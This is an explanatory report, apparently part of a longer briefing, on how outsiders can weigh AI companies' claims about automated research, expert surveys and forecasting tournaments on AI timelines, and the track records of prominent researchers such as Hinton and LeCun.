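Anthropic has published a more favorable result about judgment. Cunningham and colleagues report that in the company's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because choosing well at a single point is easier than noticing, three days into a project, that an earlier choice was wrong.

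The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work they were comparing with their own. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team, which includes Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue that AGI is not a milestone, are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They released the reviews so that others could judge, and the reviewers' objections were severe enough that bias probably didn't decide the outcome. Newer models have appeared since, and the team couldn't test the full abilities of Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 model because Anthropic had limited them in AI research.

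The result should change a forecast only slightly. Before the runs, the collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a "weak accept", so most of them expected rejection. It is also unclear how much AI progress depends on such open-ended research. If companies can make most of that progress by improving measurable scores, agents that are poor at writing papers could still speed it up a lot.

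### Reasons to overstate and to understate

AI companies have reasons to exaggerate how much of their research AI does. A company whose AI is building the next AI looks like a better investment and a more exciting place to work. OpenAI had also publicly promised an AI research intern by September 2026, which gave it a reason to conclude that month that it had met the goal.

AI companies also have reasons to understate how much AI is speeding up their research. Evidence that research is accelerating dangerously makes regulation more likely, and it may require a company to adopt expensive safeguards under its own safety policy. Publishing details could also help rivals. Anthropic's claim that its research is not yet twice as fast would be modest in marketing, but it appeared in a report about risk, where a low figure is reassuring.

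Outsiders can't always tell how a company's interests bias its statements. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that when OpenAI published its figures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Slowing down would cost OpenAI money, which makes his call more credible. But it also implies that OpenAI's technology is extraordinarily powerful, and rules can be easier for large companies to follow than for small ones.

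Companies have incentives both to overstate and to understate their progress, so outsiders can't correct for this by treating every claim as exaggerated. They can instead give more weight to details that serve neither purpose especially well. A good example is OpenAI's figure for how often people had to step in, which makes the agents look less impressive without showing that they are safe.

### Making the reports checkable

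Fixed definitions would be most useful for following a trend. Anthropic plans to publish its index regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, and it has urged other developers to report similar figures using a public method. OpenAI already sorts its agents' work using a list of research tasks from Epoch AI, which hopes such a list will give companies a common vocabulary. But the two companies' figures can't yet be compared, because OpenAI's breakdown counts the text its agents generate, while Anthropic's index rates how much of the work Claude does.

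When a company's own models do the rating, the index will rise if a new model gives the same records higher ratings than the old one did, even if nothing else has changed. The company could detect this by having each new model re-rate the same sample of old records.

Outside evaluators can find weaknesses that readers of a finished report would miss. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing. It also criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR wrote one version of its review for the report as it stood in April and another that allowed for changes it expected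 Anthropic to make, which suggests that outside criticism can improve these reports.

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to go further by embedding evaluators from several organizations inside the company, with access to systems and data comparable to its employees', according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. How much outsiders learn will depend on what the evaluators may publish, and evaluators are less useful if they need permission to report bad news. METR, for example, needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post about GPT-5.6 Sol.

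Cunningham and colleagues list figures that companies could release without revealing much, such as how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI produced. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If managers answered that extra researchers would hardly help without more computing power, automating researchers' work would hardly help either.

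Finally, companies could publish their failures. A company could list a set of research projects before giving them to agents, then report how every one turned out and how many hours its staff spent fixing them. Outsiders could then see whether the success rate was 5% or 50%, even if the company kept the technical details secret.

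## What surveyed experts predicted and how accurate they were

Surveys collect forecasts from hundreds or thousands of people, many of whom don't work for the companies whose progress they are judging. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has conducted the longest-running survey of AI researchers four times since 2016.

### How AI Impacts gets its dates

For the 2023 round, AI Impacts collected the names of everyone who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. It found about 18,500 working email addresses, offered $50 for taking part, and received 2,778 replies (15%), according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

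A low response rate is a problem only if the people who replied think differently from those who didn't. Grace and colleagues found that most groups replied at similar rates, although authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely as average to take part. It is harder to check whether enthusiasts were more likely to reply, and Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of this kind may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field.

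The main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which machines beat human workers at every task. Each respondent gives three probabilities, each paired with a date. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three points and averages the curves. The headline date is the year the average curve reaches 50%.

Averaging the curves prevents one person who answers "in a thousand years" from moving the result by decades, as could happen in a simple average of dates. But it hides how much respondents disagree. The 2023 average gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, which would be the result if every respondent gave 10%, or if a tenth of them were certain and the rest gave it no chance.

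### One event, two dates

AI Impacts asked some respondents instead about "full automation of labor," the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023, respondents asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, while those asked about full automation gave that a 50% chance by 2116.

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every occupation. The dates should be close together, yet they are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why, but they point to some differences between the questions:

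- Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- People asked about full automation first gave dates for four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to go.
- Respondents may not think of an occupation as just a set of tasks.

The first difference seems too small to explain much of the gap, unless researchers expect a disaster that stops science for decades. The second is a more plausible explanation, because someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who is thinking about "tasks" in general.

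A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Some respondents named the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, while others gave the chance that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's.

Most respondents have probably never worked out a date for HLMI, so they come up with one when asked, based on whatever the question brings to mind. An outsider who quotes "2047" should therefore allow for an error of decades from the question's wording alone. Averaging 2047 and 2116 wouldn't help, since nobody has a reason to think the true date is halfway between two inconsistent answers.

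Question wording and where researchers studied both influenced forecasts, though neither has much to do with evidence about AI. In the first three rounds, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. Differences in technical knowledge seem unlikely to explain this gap.

Some answers vary less with the wording of the question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that in 2023, four differently worded questions about human extinction or similarly bad outcomes from AI each got a median answer of 5% or 10%. That range is a fair description of what researchers say, though they could all be wrong by the same amount.

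### Comparing the rounds

A change between two rounds is more informative than either date, because AI Impacts has kept the main questions nearly identical.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Both dates have moved earlier since 2022, so the shift probably reflects a real change of opinion. It also suggests that researchers had been slow to respond to evidence. A single jump of 13 years could be a reasonable reaction to a surprising year, and ChatGPT appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. But if researchers can expect their next estimate to be earlier again, they should make their current estimate earlier.

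AI Impacts published the latest round in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The answers were already 21 months old and predate most of the results described in this report. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the response rate had fallen to 10% and the gap between the two dates had narrowed to 56 years. That gap is still far too large. The article also reports that the median answer to the general question about extinction or permanent loss of human power had doubled to 10%.

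According to Portfolio, AI Impacts also thinks the survey reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues it recruits from. Their absence probably makes the predicted dates later. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that those in universities were more skeptical of explosive growth than those at the companies. The company researchers may know more, or they may have absorbed their employers' expectations, and a survey can't show which.

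Definitions can change survey answers even more than wording can. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, from the technology site Playtech, reports an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers in which 22% said that AGI already existed. The survey defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is a much lower bar than HLMI. With so few respondents, the 22% could easily be off by eight points even if the sample were random.

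### A panel that answers repeatedly

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids some of these problems by repeatedly asking the same people new questions, most of which will have clear answers within a few years. Its experts are computer scientists, economists, people who work in the AI industry and AI policy researchers. Of the 76 industry members who completed the first three surveys, 20 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

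Experts and superforecasters usually give similar forecasts. Where they differ, experts tend to expect more progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The public expects less than experts in 71% of forecasts, Portfolio reports. For example, the median expert thought AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10%.

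The differences within each group can be much larger. A quarter of the experts gave a chance of 81% or more that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. Readers can therefore infer little about what someone will predict from the fact that they are an expert, and a newspaper can easily find an expert with a bold or a cautious view if it wants one.

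In April and May 2026, LEAP asked its panel when AGI would arrive. According to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), LEAP defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of professionals in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median date was 2050, eight years later than the HLMI date in AI Impacts' latest survey, even though LEAP's definition leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost more than people.

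Superforecasters expected AI to overtake them at forecasting sooner than experts or the public did. ForecastBench compares AI systems' predictions with a set that superforecasters made in 2024. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters on this test by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

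Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to calling this forecast optimism about AI. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but it quotes the panelists' reasons. They said that many of the questions concern weather, sports and financial data, where access to data matters more than judgment, and that the test scores several AI systems every two weeks, so one might eventually pass by luck. These panelists expected the milestone soon partly because they thought it was easy, which is a reason to give the milestone a likelihood ratio close to 1.

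### A share mistaken for a probability

LEAP's first report misreported one of its most striking results. It described three scenarios for AI in 2030 and said that experts gave the fastest one, "rapid" progress, a 23% chance. The 23% was actually the experts' prediction of what share of LEAP's panelists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled that scenario. A critic pointed this out in the forum discussion of *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, and the institute corrected the report.

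A predicted share of votes can be very different from a probability. Suppose every expert were sure that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 and 77% would choose something slower. The average answer would be 23%, yet every expert would be certain that "rapid" would lose the vote.

The institute had good reason to ask about votes, since no official body will announce which scenario came true and a vote provides a result to score forecasts against. But the 23% figure doesn't measure how likely experts think rapid progress is or how much they disagree about it. Any briefing that copied the original sentence before the correction needs updating.

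### What economists and AI experts disagree about

If one expert predicts that AI will transform the economy and another predicts that it won't, they may disagree about how capable AI will become or about what capable AI would do. A 2026 study from the National Bureau of Economic Research, led by Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve, tried to separate the two. Its participants were 401 ordinary Americans, 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, and 38 superforecasters, according to the newsletter Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?*

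Participants estimated how likely AI progress was to be slow, moderate or rapid by 2030. They also predicted a range for economic growth in each scenario. Karger's team then broke down the variance of all these forecasts. Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean.

The method amounts to generating a growth rate in three steps. Pick a forecaster at random. Pick a scenario, using that forecaster's own probabilities. Then pick a growth rate from the range that the forecaster gave for that scenario. Repeating this many times produces a wide spread of growth rates, and the variance of that spread is the sum of four parts:

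total variance = uncertainty within scenarios + disagreement within scenarios + uncertainty about the scenario + disagreement about the scenario

"Uncertainty" here means one person's doubt, and "disagreement" means the difference between people. The team first illustrated this with two invented forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens and 2% otherwise. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth if it happens and 2.4% otherwise. The table compares that example with the combined real answers from economists and AI experts.

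| Source of variance | Invented example, growth | Experts, growth in 2030 | Experts, growth in 2050 | Experts, share of adults in the labor force in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty within scenarios | 8% | 79% | 69% | 45% |
| Disagreement within scenarios | 3% | 16% | 26% | 52% |
| Uncertainty about the scenario | 78% | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 11% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

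Unlike the two invented forecasters' predictions, the real forecasters' predictions depend very little on how fast AI advances. Most of the variance in their growth forecasts for 2030 comes from each person's uncertainty about growth within a given scenario. Almost all of the disagreement between them is about how a given level of AI would affect the economy, and by 2050 this disagreement is the largest source of variance in their labor force forecasts.

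The scenario accounts for so little of the variance because the experts expected similar growth in all three. Their median forecasts for 2030 were 2.0% a year with slow progress, 2.9% with moderate progress and 3.5% with rapid progress. If they had expected 20% with rapid progress, the scenario would have accounted for most of the variance. The experts mostly don't believe that even very capable AI would transform the economy by 2030. The result reflects that belief but can't show whether it is right, so it isn't evidence that the speed of AI progress doesn't matter to the economy.

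The team also dropped answers that contradicted each other, including 7% of the economists' growth forecasts for 2030, 22% of the AI experts' and 38% of the public's. Many people evidently find it hard to give consistent probabilities for several scenarios.

LEAP put a shorter version of the questions to its own panel in February 2026. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median computer scientist expected economic growth of 5% in 2030 and the median economist expected 3%. Both groups were already assuming rapid progress, so showing the economists another impressive AI system would do little to close the gap. It would be more useful to ask both groups what would stop such a system from raising growth, since they will name particular bottlenecks that an outsider can check.

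### Scoring a tournament

None of these forecasts reaches far enough into the past to show who is good at this. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament does somewhat better. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and asked them 172 questions about threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the chance that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions:

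| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The Olympiad result alone gives a likelihood ratio of 3.7 in favor of the experts' view over the superforecasters'. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives about 65, but that counts much the same evidence four times, because all four results came from better language models. A ratio of 3 or 4 is more reasonable.

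This doesn't prove that the experts understood AI better. Both groups overestimated progress on climate technology, and the specialists were further off. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median specialist predicted 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Specialists may simply expect more from whatever technology they work on, which would make their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for carbon capture.

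Across all the questions in their fields, experts were about as accurate as superforecasters. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough that it could be due to chance. So an outsider has no general reason to trust one group over the other. On AI specifically, there is some reason to trust the experts more, but it comes from only four related questions.

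Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as a tournament participant at the 3rd percentile. Education and an interest in the news evidently don't make up for a lack of forecasting practice or subject knowledge. An outsider who feels sure that the forecasters are wrong about next year has reason to doubt herself, because she belongs to the group that predicted least accurately.

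### Simple rules did as well as people

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

Always predicting "no change" naturally does well on such questions. Someone who predicts every year that there will be no nuclear war will score very well until one happens. The same rule would have done badly on the AI questions, where AI systems' scores rose quickly, so its overall success is no reason to expect AI to stop improving.

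Trend extrapolation is more useful. When a measure has risen steadily, an outsider can start from the trend and ask anyone who predicts something else to explain why. But this works only for things that have been measured over time, such as benchmark scores and time horizons. Karnofsky pointed out that there is no such data for transformative AI.

The tournament's organizers had also hoped to use accuracy on short-term questions to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust. They found no correlation between short-term accuracy and worry about catastrophe by 2100. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried than the least accurate quarter.

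The finding is weaker than it sounds, though, because with only 38 questions, luck plays a large part in anyone's score. Luck has no relation to views about 2100, so it could hide a real difference between how the best forecasters and the others see the long-term risk.

### What averaging can and can't fix

Combining forecasts was the clearest way to improve accuracy. The median of the participants' answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant. The medians may have been slightly more accurate than predicting no change, but they were no more accurate than extrapolating trends.

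Averaging forecasts works because some errors cancel out. If the right answer is 50 and two people say 30 and 80, their average of 55 is closer than either. Errors don't cancel when everyone is wrong in the same direction. If the two people say 10 and 20, their average of 15 is better than one answer and worse than the other. Forecasts of AI benchmarks have mostly been too low, so a median from a thousand people can look authoritative and still be far too low.

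For rare events, the method of averaging matters too. If nine forecasters give an event a 1% chance and a tenth forecaster gives it 60%, the median is 1% but the mean is 6.9%. The median limits the influence of a crank, but also that of a person who might know something the others don't. An outsider comparing two published figures for the risk of an AI catastrophe first needs to know whether each is a median or a mean.

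### What has happened since

Some of the forecasts that LEAP collected in 2025 can also now be checked, and most of the misses underestimated progress. In November and December 2025, the panel predicted the best score that AI would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

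That is five years early, but the hard section had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out below the institute's post, so the forecast for 2026 was about two problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had each solved only one, but together they had solved three different problems. On a test this small, an error of three problems can make a forecaster appear to have misjudged the whole field.

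Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared more of the forecasts with later results:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most expected 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters expected $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
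| Share of work tasks that AI assists with | Most expected 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Growth and employment | Most expected no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while experts underestimated it by less. He is on the panel and had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he may have been more inclined to notice forecasts that were too low. Still, the first two results had passed their predicted levels months before the deadline, and he counts his own misses too.

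The experts' largest error was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof less than two years after the survey.

Todd gives two reasons why his early forecasts were too low, and both could apply to other people. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often predicted something between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly low scores can grow. A score that rises from 2% to 4% in a year and keeps doubling will reach 32% three years later, but it is natural to add two points a year and expect 10%.

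These errors have much the same cause, so they should count as one or two surprises about the speed of progress instead of half a dozen. An outsider can reasonably expect new forecasts of benchmark scores to be too low as well, at least until forecasters catch up with the faster trend. The same forecasters have so far been about right on growth and employment, so an outsider has no similar reason to adjust those forecasts.

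The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he has said so, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in favor of the experts, and someone who had trusted the two groups equally should become 90% confident in the experts' view. If he hasn't, the ratio will be 0.92, and that person's confidence should fall only from 50% to 48%.

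## Prizes, citations and the accuracy of eminent experts

Journalists often introduce someone who forecasts powerful AI as a Nobel laureate or as the most cited scientist in the field. Both labels reflect other researchers' judgment of past research. Prize committees consider whether a piece of work changed its field, usually years afterward, rather than whether the winner's predictions came true. Few scientists have made enough dated predictions for anyone to check their accuracy.

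Successful researchers might also be better forecasters, since backing the right idea twenty years early can take foresight, though it can also be luck. If a hundred scientists each back a different unlikely idea and one idea works, its backer will win the prize even if all hundred were guessing. To find out whether eminent people have better foresight than others, researchers have to compare the two groups' predictions.

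### A test with 208 experts

DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, made that comparison with their own experiment. Nearly 10,000 online workers pressed buttons for ten minutes under 18 conditions, which differed in how the instructions motivated them. For example, some workers earned more for a higher score, while others earned money for charity. DellaVigna and Pope showed academic experts the results for three rates of pay and asked them to predict average effort under the other 15 conditions. Of the 314 economists and psychologists they contacted, 208 gave complete forecasts.

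The experts' average forecast missed the true result by about 5%, while individual experts missed by 8% on average. The average forecast beat 96% of the individuals. On any one condition, 37% of the experts beat the average forecast, but they were mostly different people from one condition to the next. An outsider could get most of this benefit by averaging just five of the 208 experts, which removed almost three-quarters of the extra error that came from asking one.

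In DellaVigna and Pope's study, more eminent experts were no better at predicting experimental results. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and doctoral students did at least as well as the professors. The least-cited third of the experts was the most accurate. When they published the study in a journal, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) claimed only that citations, rank and field did not correlate with accuracy, which is the safer conclusion. Experts who had written a paper on the idea behind a condition predicted its result no better than the others. Highly cited professors didn't rush through the survey, so carelessness probably doesn't explain why they weren't more accurate.

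The best guide to people's accuracy was how well they had predicted something else. Using such measures, DellaVigna and Pope picked out the most promising 20% of the undergraduates and doctoral students, who then beat the experts by 15%. Yet the experts expected their highly cited colleagues to predict better. This is a problem for outsiders who rely on scientists' opinions of one another, because the scientists made the same mistake an outsider might.

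The experts were predicting variations on one simple task, and they had seen three of the results. AI researchers have no earlier arrivals of transformative AI to calibrate against. All 208 experts were specialists of some kind, so the study can't show that eminent experts predict no better than laypeople. It does suggest that an outsider shouldn't rank two AI professors' forecasts by how often each professor is cited.

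### Does it help to know the subject?

In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) found a similar pattern in a much larger collection of 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had produced results. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in a project's field made no difference. People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate.

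*Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* describes another set of tournaments, in which knowledge of the subject did help. Teams of social scientists predicted how measures such as political polarization and life satisfaction would change from month to month. On average they did no better than simple statistical models or the combined guesses of 802 members of the public, but scientists with expertise in the subject were more accurate. According to UCLA Anderson Review, accuracy was linked to having published on the topic rather than to how expert the scientists felt.

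One possible reason for the difference is that the tournaments used measures that specialists had followed for years, while DellaVigna and his colleagues mostly asked about new experiments. If so, AI researchers should have an advantage in predicting scores on tests they work with, but less of an advantage in predicting what AI will do to wages.

Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, found a clear gap between experts and the public. They asked Germans whether the government should spend more on schools. Before asking, they told some respondents how much it already spent, let others click to find out, and gave the rest no information. They then asked 127 economics professors and about 1,000 members of the public to predict how many people in each group would support higher spending.

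| Group in the survey | Actual support | Professors' average forecast | Public's average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received no information | 77% | 65% | 47% |
| Learned the current spending | 59% | 49% | 41% |
| Could look up the current spending | 72% | 53% | 40% |

The professors' estimates were closer every time but always too low, so asking more professors wouldn't have corrected the error. Specialists in education economics did no better than other economists, but only about 8% of the professors, roughly ten people, had published in that field, which is too few to detect a modest advantage.

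Members of the public who had searched online or said they knew of related studies made worse predictions than those who hadn't. Grewenig and colleagues told another group that 78% of people had supported higher spending in a similar survey the year before. This raised the group's average forecast only from 47% to 53%.

The study is good evidence for trusting a group of experts over one's own hunch, at least on questions close to their work. Economists regularly study public spending and surveys. AI researchers know how to build AI systems, but their training doesn't cover how quickly hospitals or law firms will adopt them.

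### Fame and accuracy

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting roughly 28,000 predictions about politics and economics from some 280 experts. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011), which he wrote with Dan Gardner, reports that on average the experts did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than simple rules that always predicted more of the same.

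The forecasters Tetlock called "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and often say "however", were more accurate than those he called "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. Foxes also learned more from surprises. Jason Collins notes in *Expert Political judgment* that when events went against them, foxes changed their probabilities by about 59% of the amount Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs by only 19%.

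Tetlock reported in *The Problem with Punditry* that hedgehogs made more mistakes but were also better known, as measured by Google hits. He blamed the news media for favoring bold claims. Experts who expected great improvements in markets and world politics gave their hopeful scenarios an average chance of 65%, and 15% came true. Experts who expected disasters gave theirs 70%, and 12% came true, but neither group lost much attention by being wrong.

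Gardner and Tetlock concluded that, for someone who already reads a good newspaper attentively, a doctorate, tenure or a Nobel Prize adds almost nothing to the accuracy of political and economic forecasts. AI might be different, because its researchers study the technology directly, while political forecasters can't study future revolutions that way. Media attention is also not the same as a scientific prize.

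But a prize brings media attention, and then the same selection begins. A laureate who says that machines will overtake us in five years, or that the whole approach is a dead end, makes a better headline than one who says it could take anywhere from five to forty. Even if every laureate were careful, outsiders would mostly hear their least careful statements. Outsiders can learn more from the full interview by checking whether the laureate gave a probability and said what would change their mind.

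### How consistently AI researchers judge papers

Citations and prizes begin with other researchers' opinions of individual papers. The NeurIPS conference organizers have twice measured how consistent those opinions are. In 2014, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who oversaw paper selection, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, or 26%. If both had accepted papers at random, at the same rate, they would have disagreed about roughly 35%. Each committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted.

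The organizers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23% of them. The conference was much larger by then, so it is somewhat reassuring that decisions had not become less consistent.

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores for the 2014 papers with the number of citations the papers later received. The scores did not predict citations among the accepted papers, but did among the rejected ones. The reviewers were evidently better at recognizing weak papers than at telling which good ones would become influential.

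Unlike the other studies, these experiments come from the field of AI. They show that specialists struggle to foresee which new ideas in their own field will matter, and forecasts of transformative AI depend partly on foreseeing this. But choosing papers is a different task from predicting when a technology will arrive. The experiments also give no reason to think that the wrong people won major prizes, because such a prize draws on years of use by thousands of researchers and so is a much more reliable judgment than one committee's vote.

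### Three winners of one prize

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed a public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun thinks such fears are greatly exaggerated.

Prizes and citations don't settle the matter, because an outsider can find a Nobel laureate to support either view. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, note that Hinton was the most cited researcher in both computer science and cognitive science when he signed the statement, and that he won the Nobel Prize in Physics the following year. That same year, the economist Daron Acemoglu shared the Nobel Prize in economics. He has warned against believing the "AI hype" and doesn't forecast AI's effects more than ten years ahead.

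The three computer scientists disagree less about dates than their public arguments suggest. In 2023, Hinton and Bengio each estimated that AI would surpass people in about 5 to 20 years, though Hinton added that he had little confidence in his estimate. LeCun wrote in 2024 that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade. They mainly dispute whether language models can reach that level and how dangerous the result would be. Someone deciding how soon to prepare could therefore get similar advice from all three.

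Hinton made his best-known forecast at a conference in Toronto in November 2016. He said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. By 2025, American hospitals were offering a record number of training places in radiology and had trouble filling vacancies for radiologists. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year, more than eight years after his forecast, that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

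Hinton was partly right about the images. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI found more cancers while doing 44% less reading. But radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for a diagnosis, and cheaper scans can lead doctors to order more of them. His forecast has been more accurate about neural networks than about hospitals, where he had no special expertise.

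LeCun, however, made a wrong prediction about his own subject. In January 2022 he told the interviewer Lex Fridman that a system trained only on text, even a future "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By 2023, language models were answering such questions correctly. This contradicts his prediction even if the models don't really understand tables, because he had said that text couldn't teach them this at all.

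### How little a short record proves

It is tempting to settle such disputes by counting who has been right more often. Suppose a laureate has made five yes-or-no predictions and four came true. The outsider wants to know whether this person is a good forecaster, who is right 70% of the time, or is doing no better than flipping a coin. The likelihood ratio is

(0.7⁴ × 0.3) / 0.5⁵ = 0.072 / 0.031 = 2.3

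An outsider who started at even odds should become 70% confident that she has found the good forecaster. Longer records prove much more:

| Correct predictions | Likelihood ratio for the 70% forecaster | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.99 | 50% |
| 4 of 5 | 2.3 | 70% |
| 5 of 5 | 5.4 | 84% |
| 14 of 20 | 5.2 | 84% |
| 35 of 50 | 61 | 98% |

Even these figures overstate the evidence of skill if the person became famous because of the predictions. If a hundred people each make five yes-or-no predictions by flipping a coin, about 19 will get at least four right. A journalist who interviews only those 19 will find that they all look like skilled forecasters. The calculation also assumes that the predictions are independent, but five correct predictions about neural networks may all follow from one correct belief.

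A confident mistake can be more informative than a short run of successes. Suppose that when careful people call something "completely obvious", they are right 95% of the time, and when overconfident people say it, they are right 60% of the time. An overconfident person is then eight times as likely to be wrong. If a speaker initially seemed equally likely to be careful or overconfident, a single miss raises the probability of overconfidence to 89%. The same reasoning applies to Hinton's "obvious" and LeCun's "never". A miss is a reason to widen the range around their next predictions, but not to believe the opposite.

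Long enough forecasting records identify good forecasters. Slate Star Codex reports that in Tetlock's later tournaments, the correlation between people's accuracy in one year and the next was 0.65, and about 70% of superforecasters kept that status. None of the three laureates has a comparable public record.

### A novice facing two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, without becoming an expert, and listed five sources of evidence:

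- the arguments that each expert gives, and how each answers the other's
- how many other experts agree with each side
- what people who can judge expertise think of the two, including the credentials they have awarded them
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Novices usually can't judge a technical argument directly. Goldman suggested that they can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, although a quick, smooth reply may only show skill at debating.

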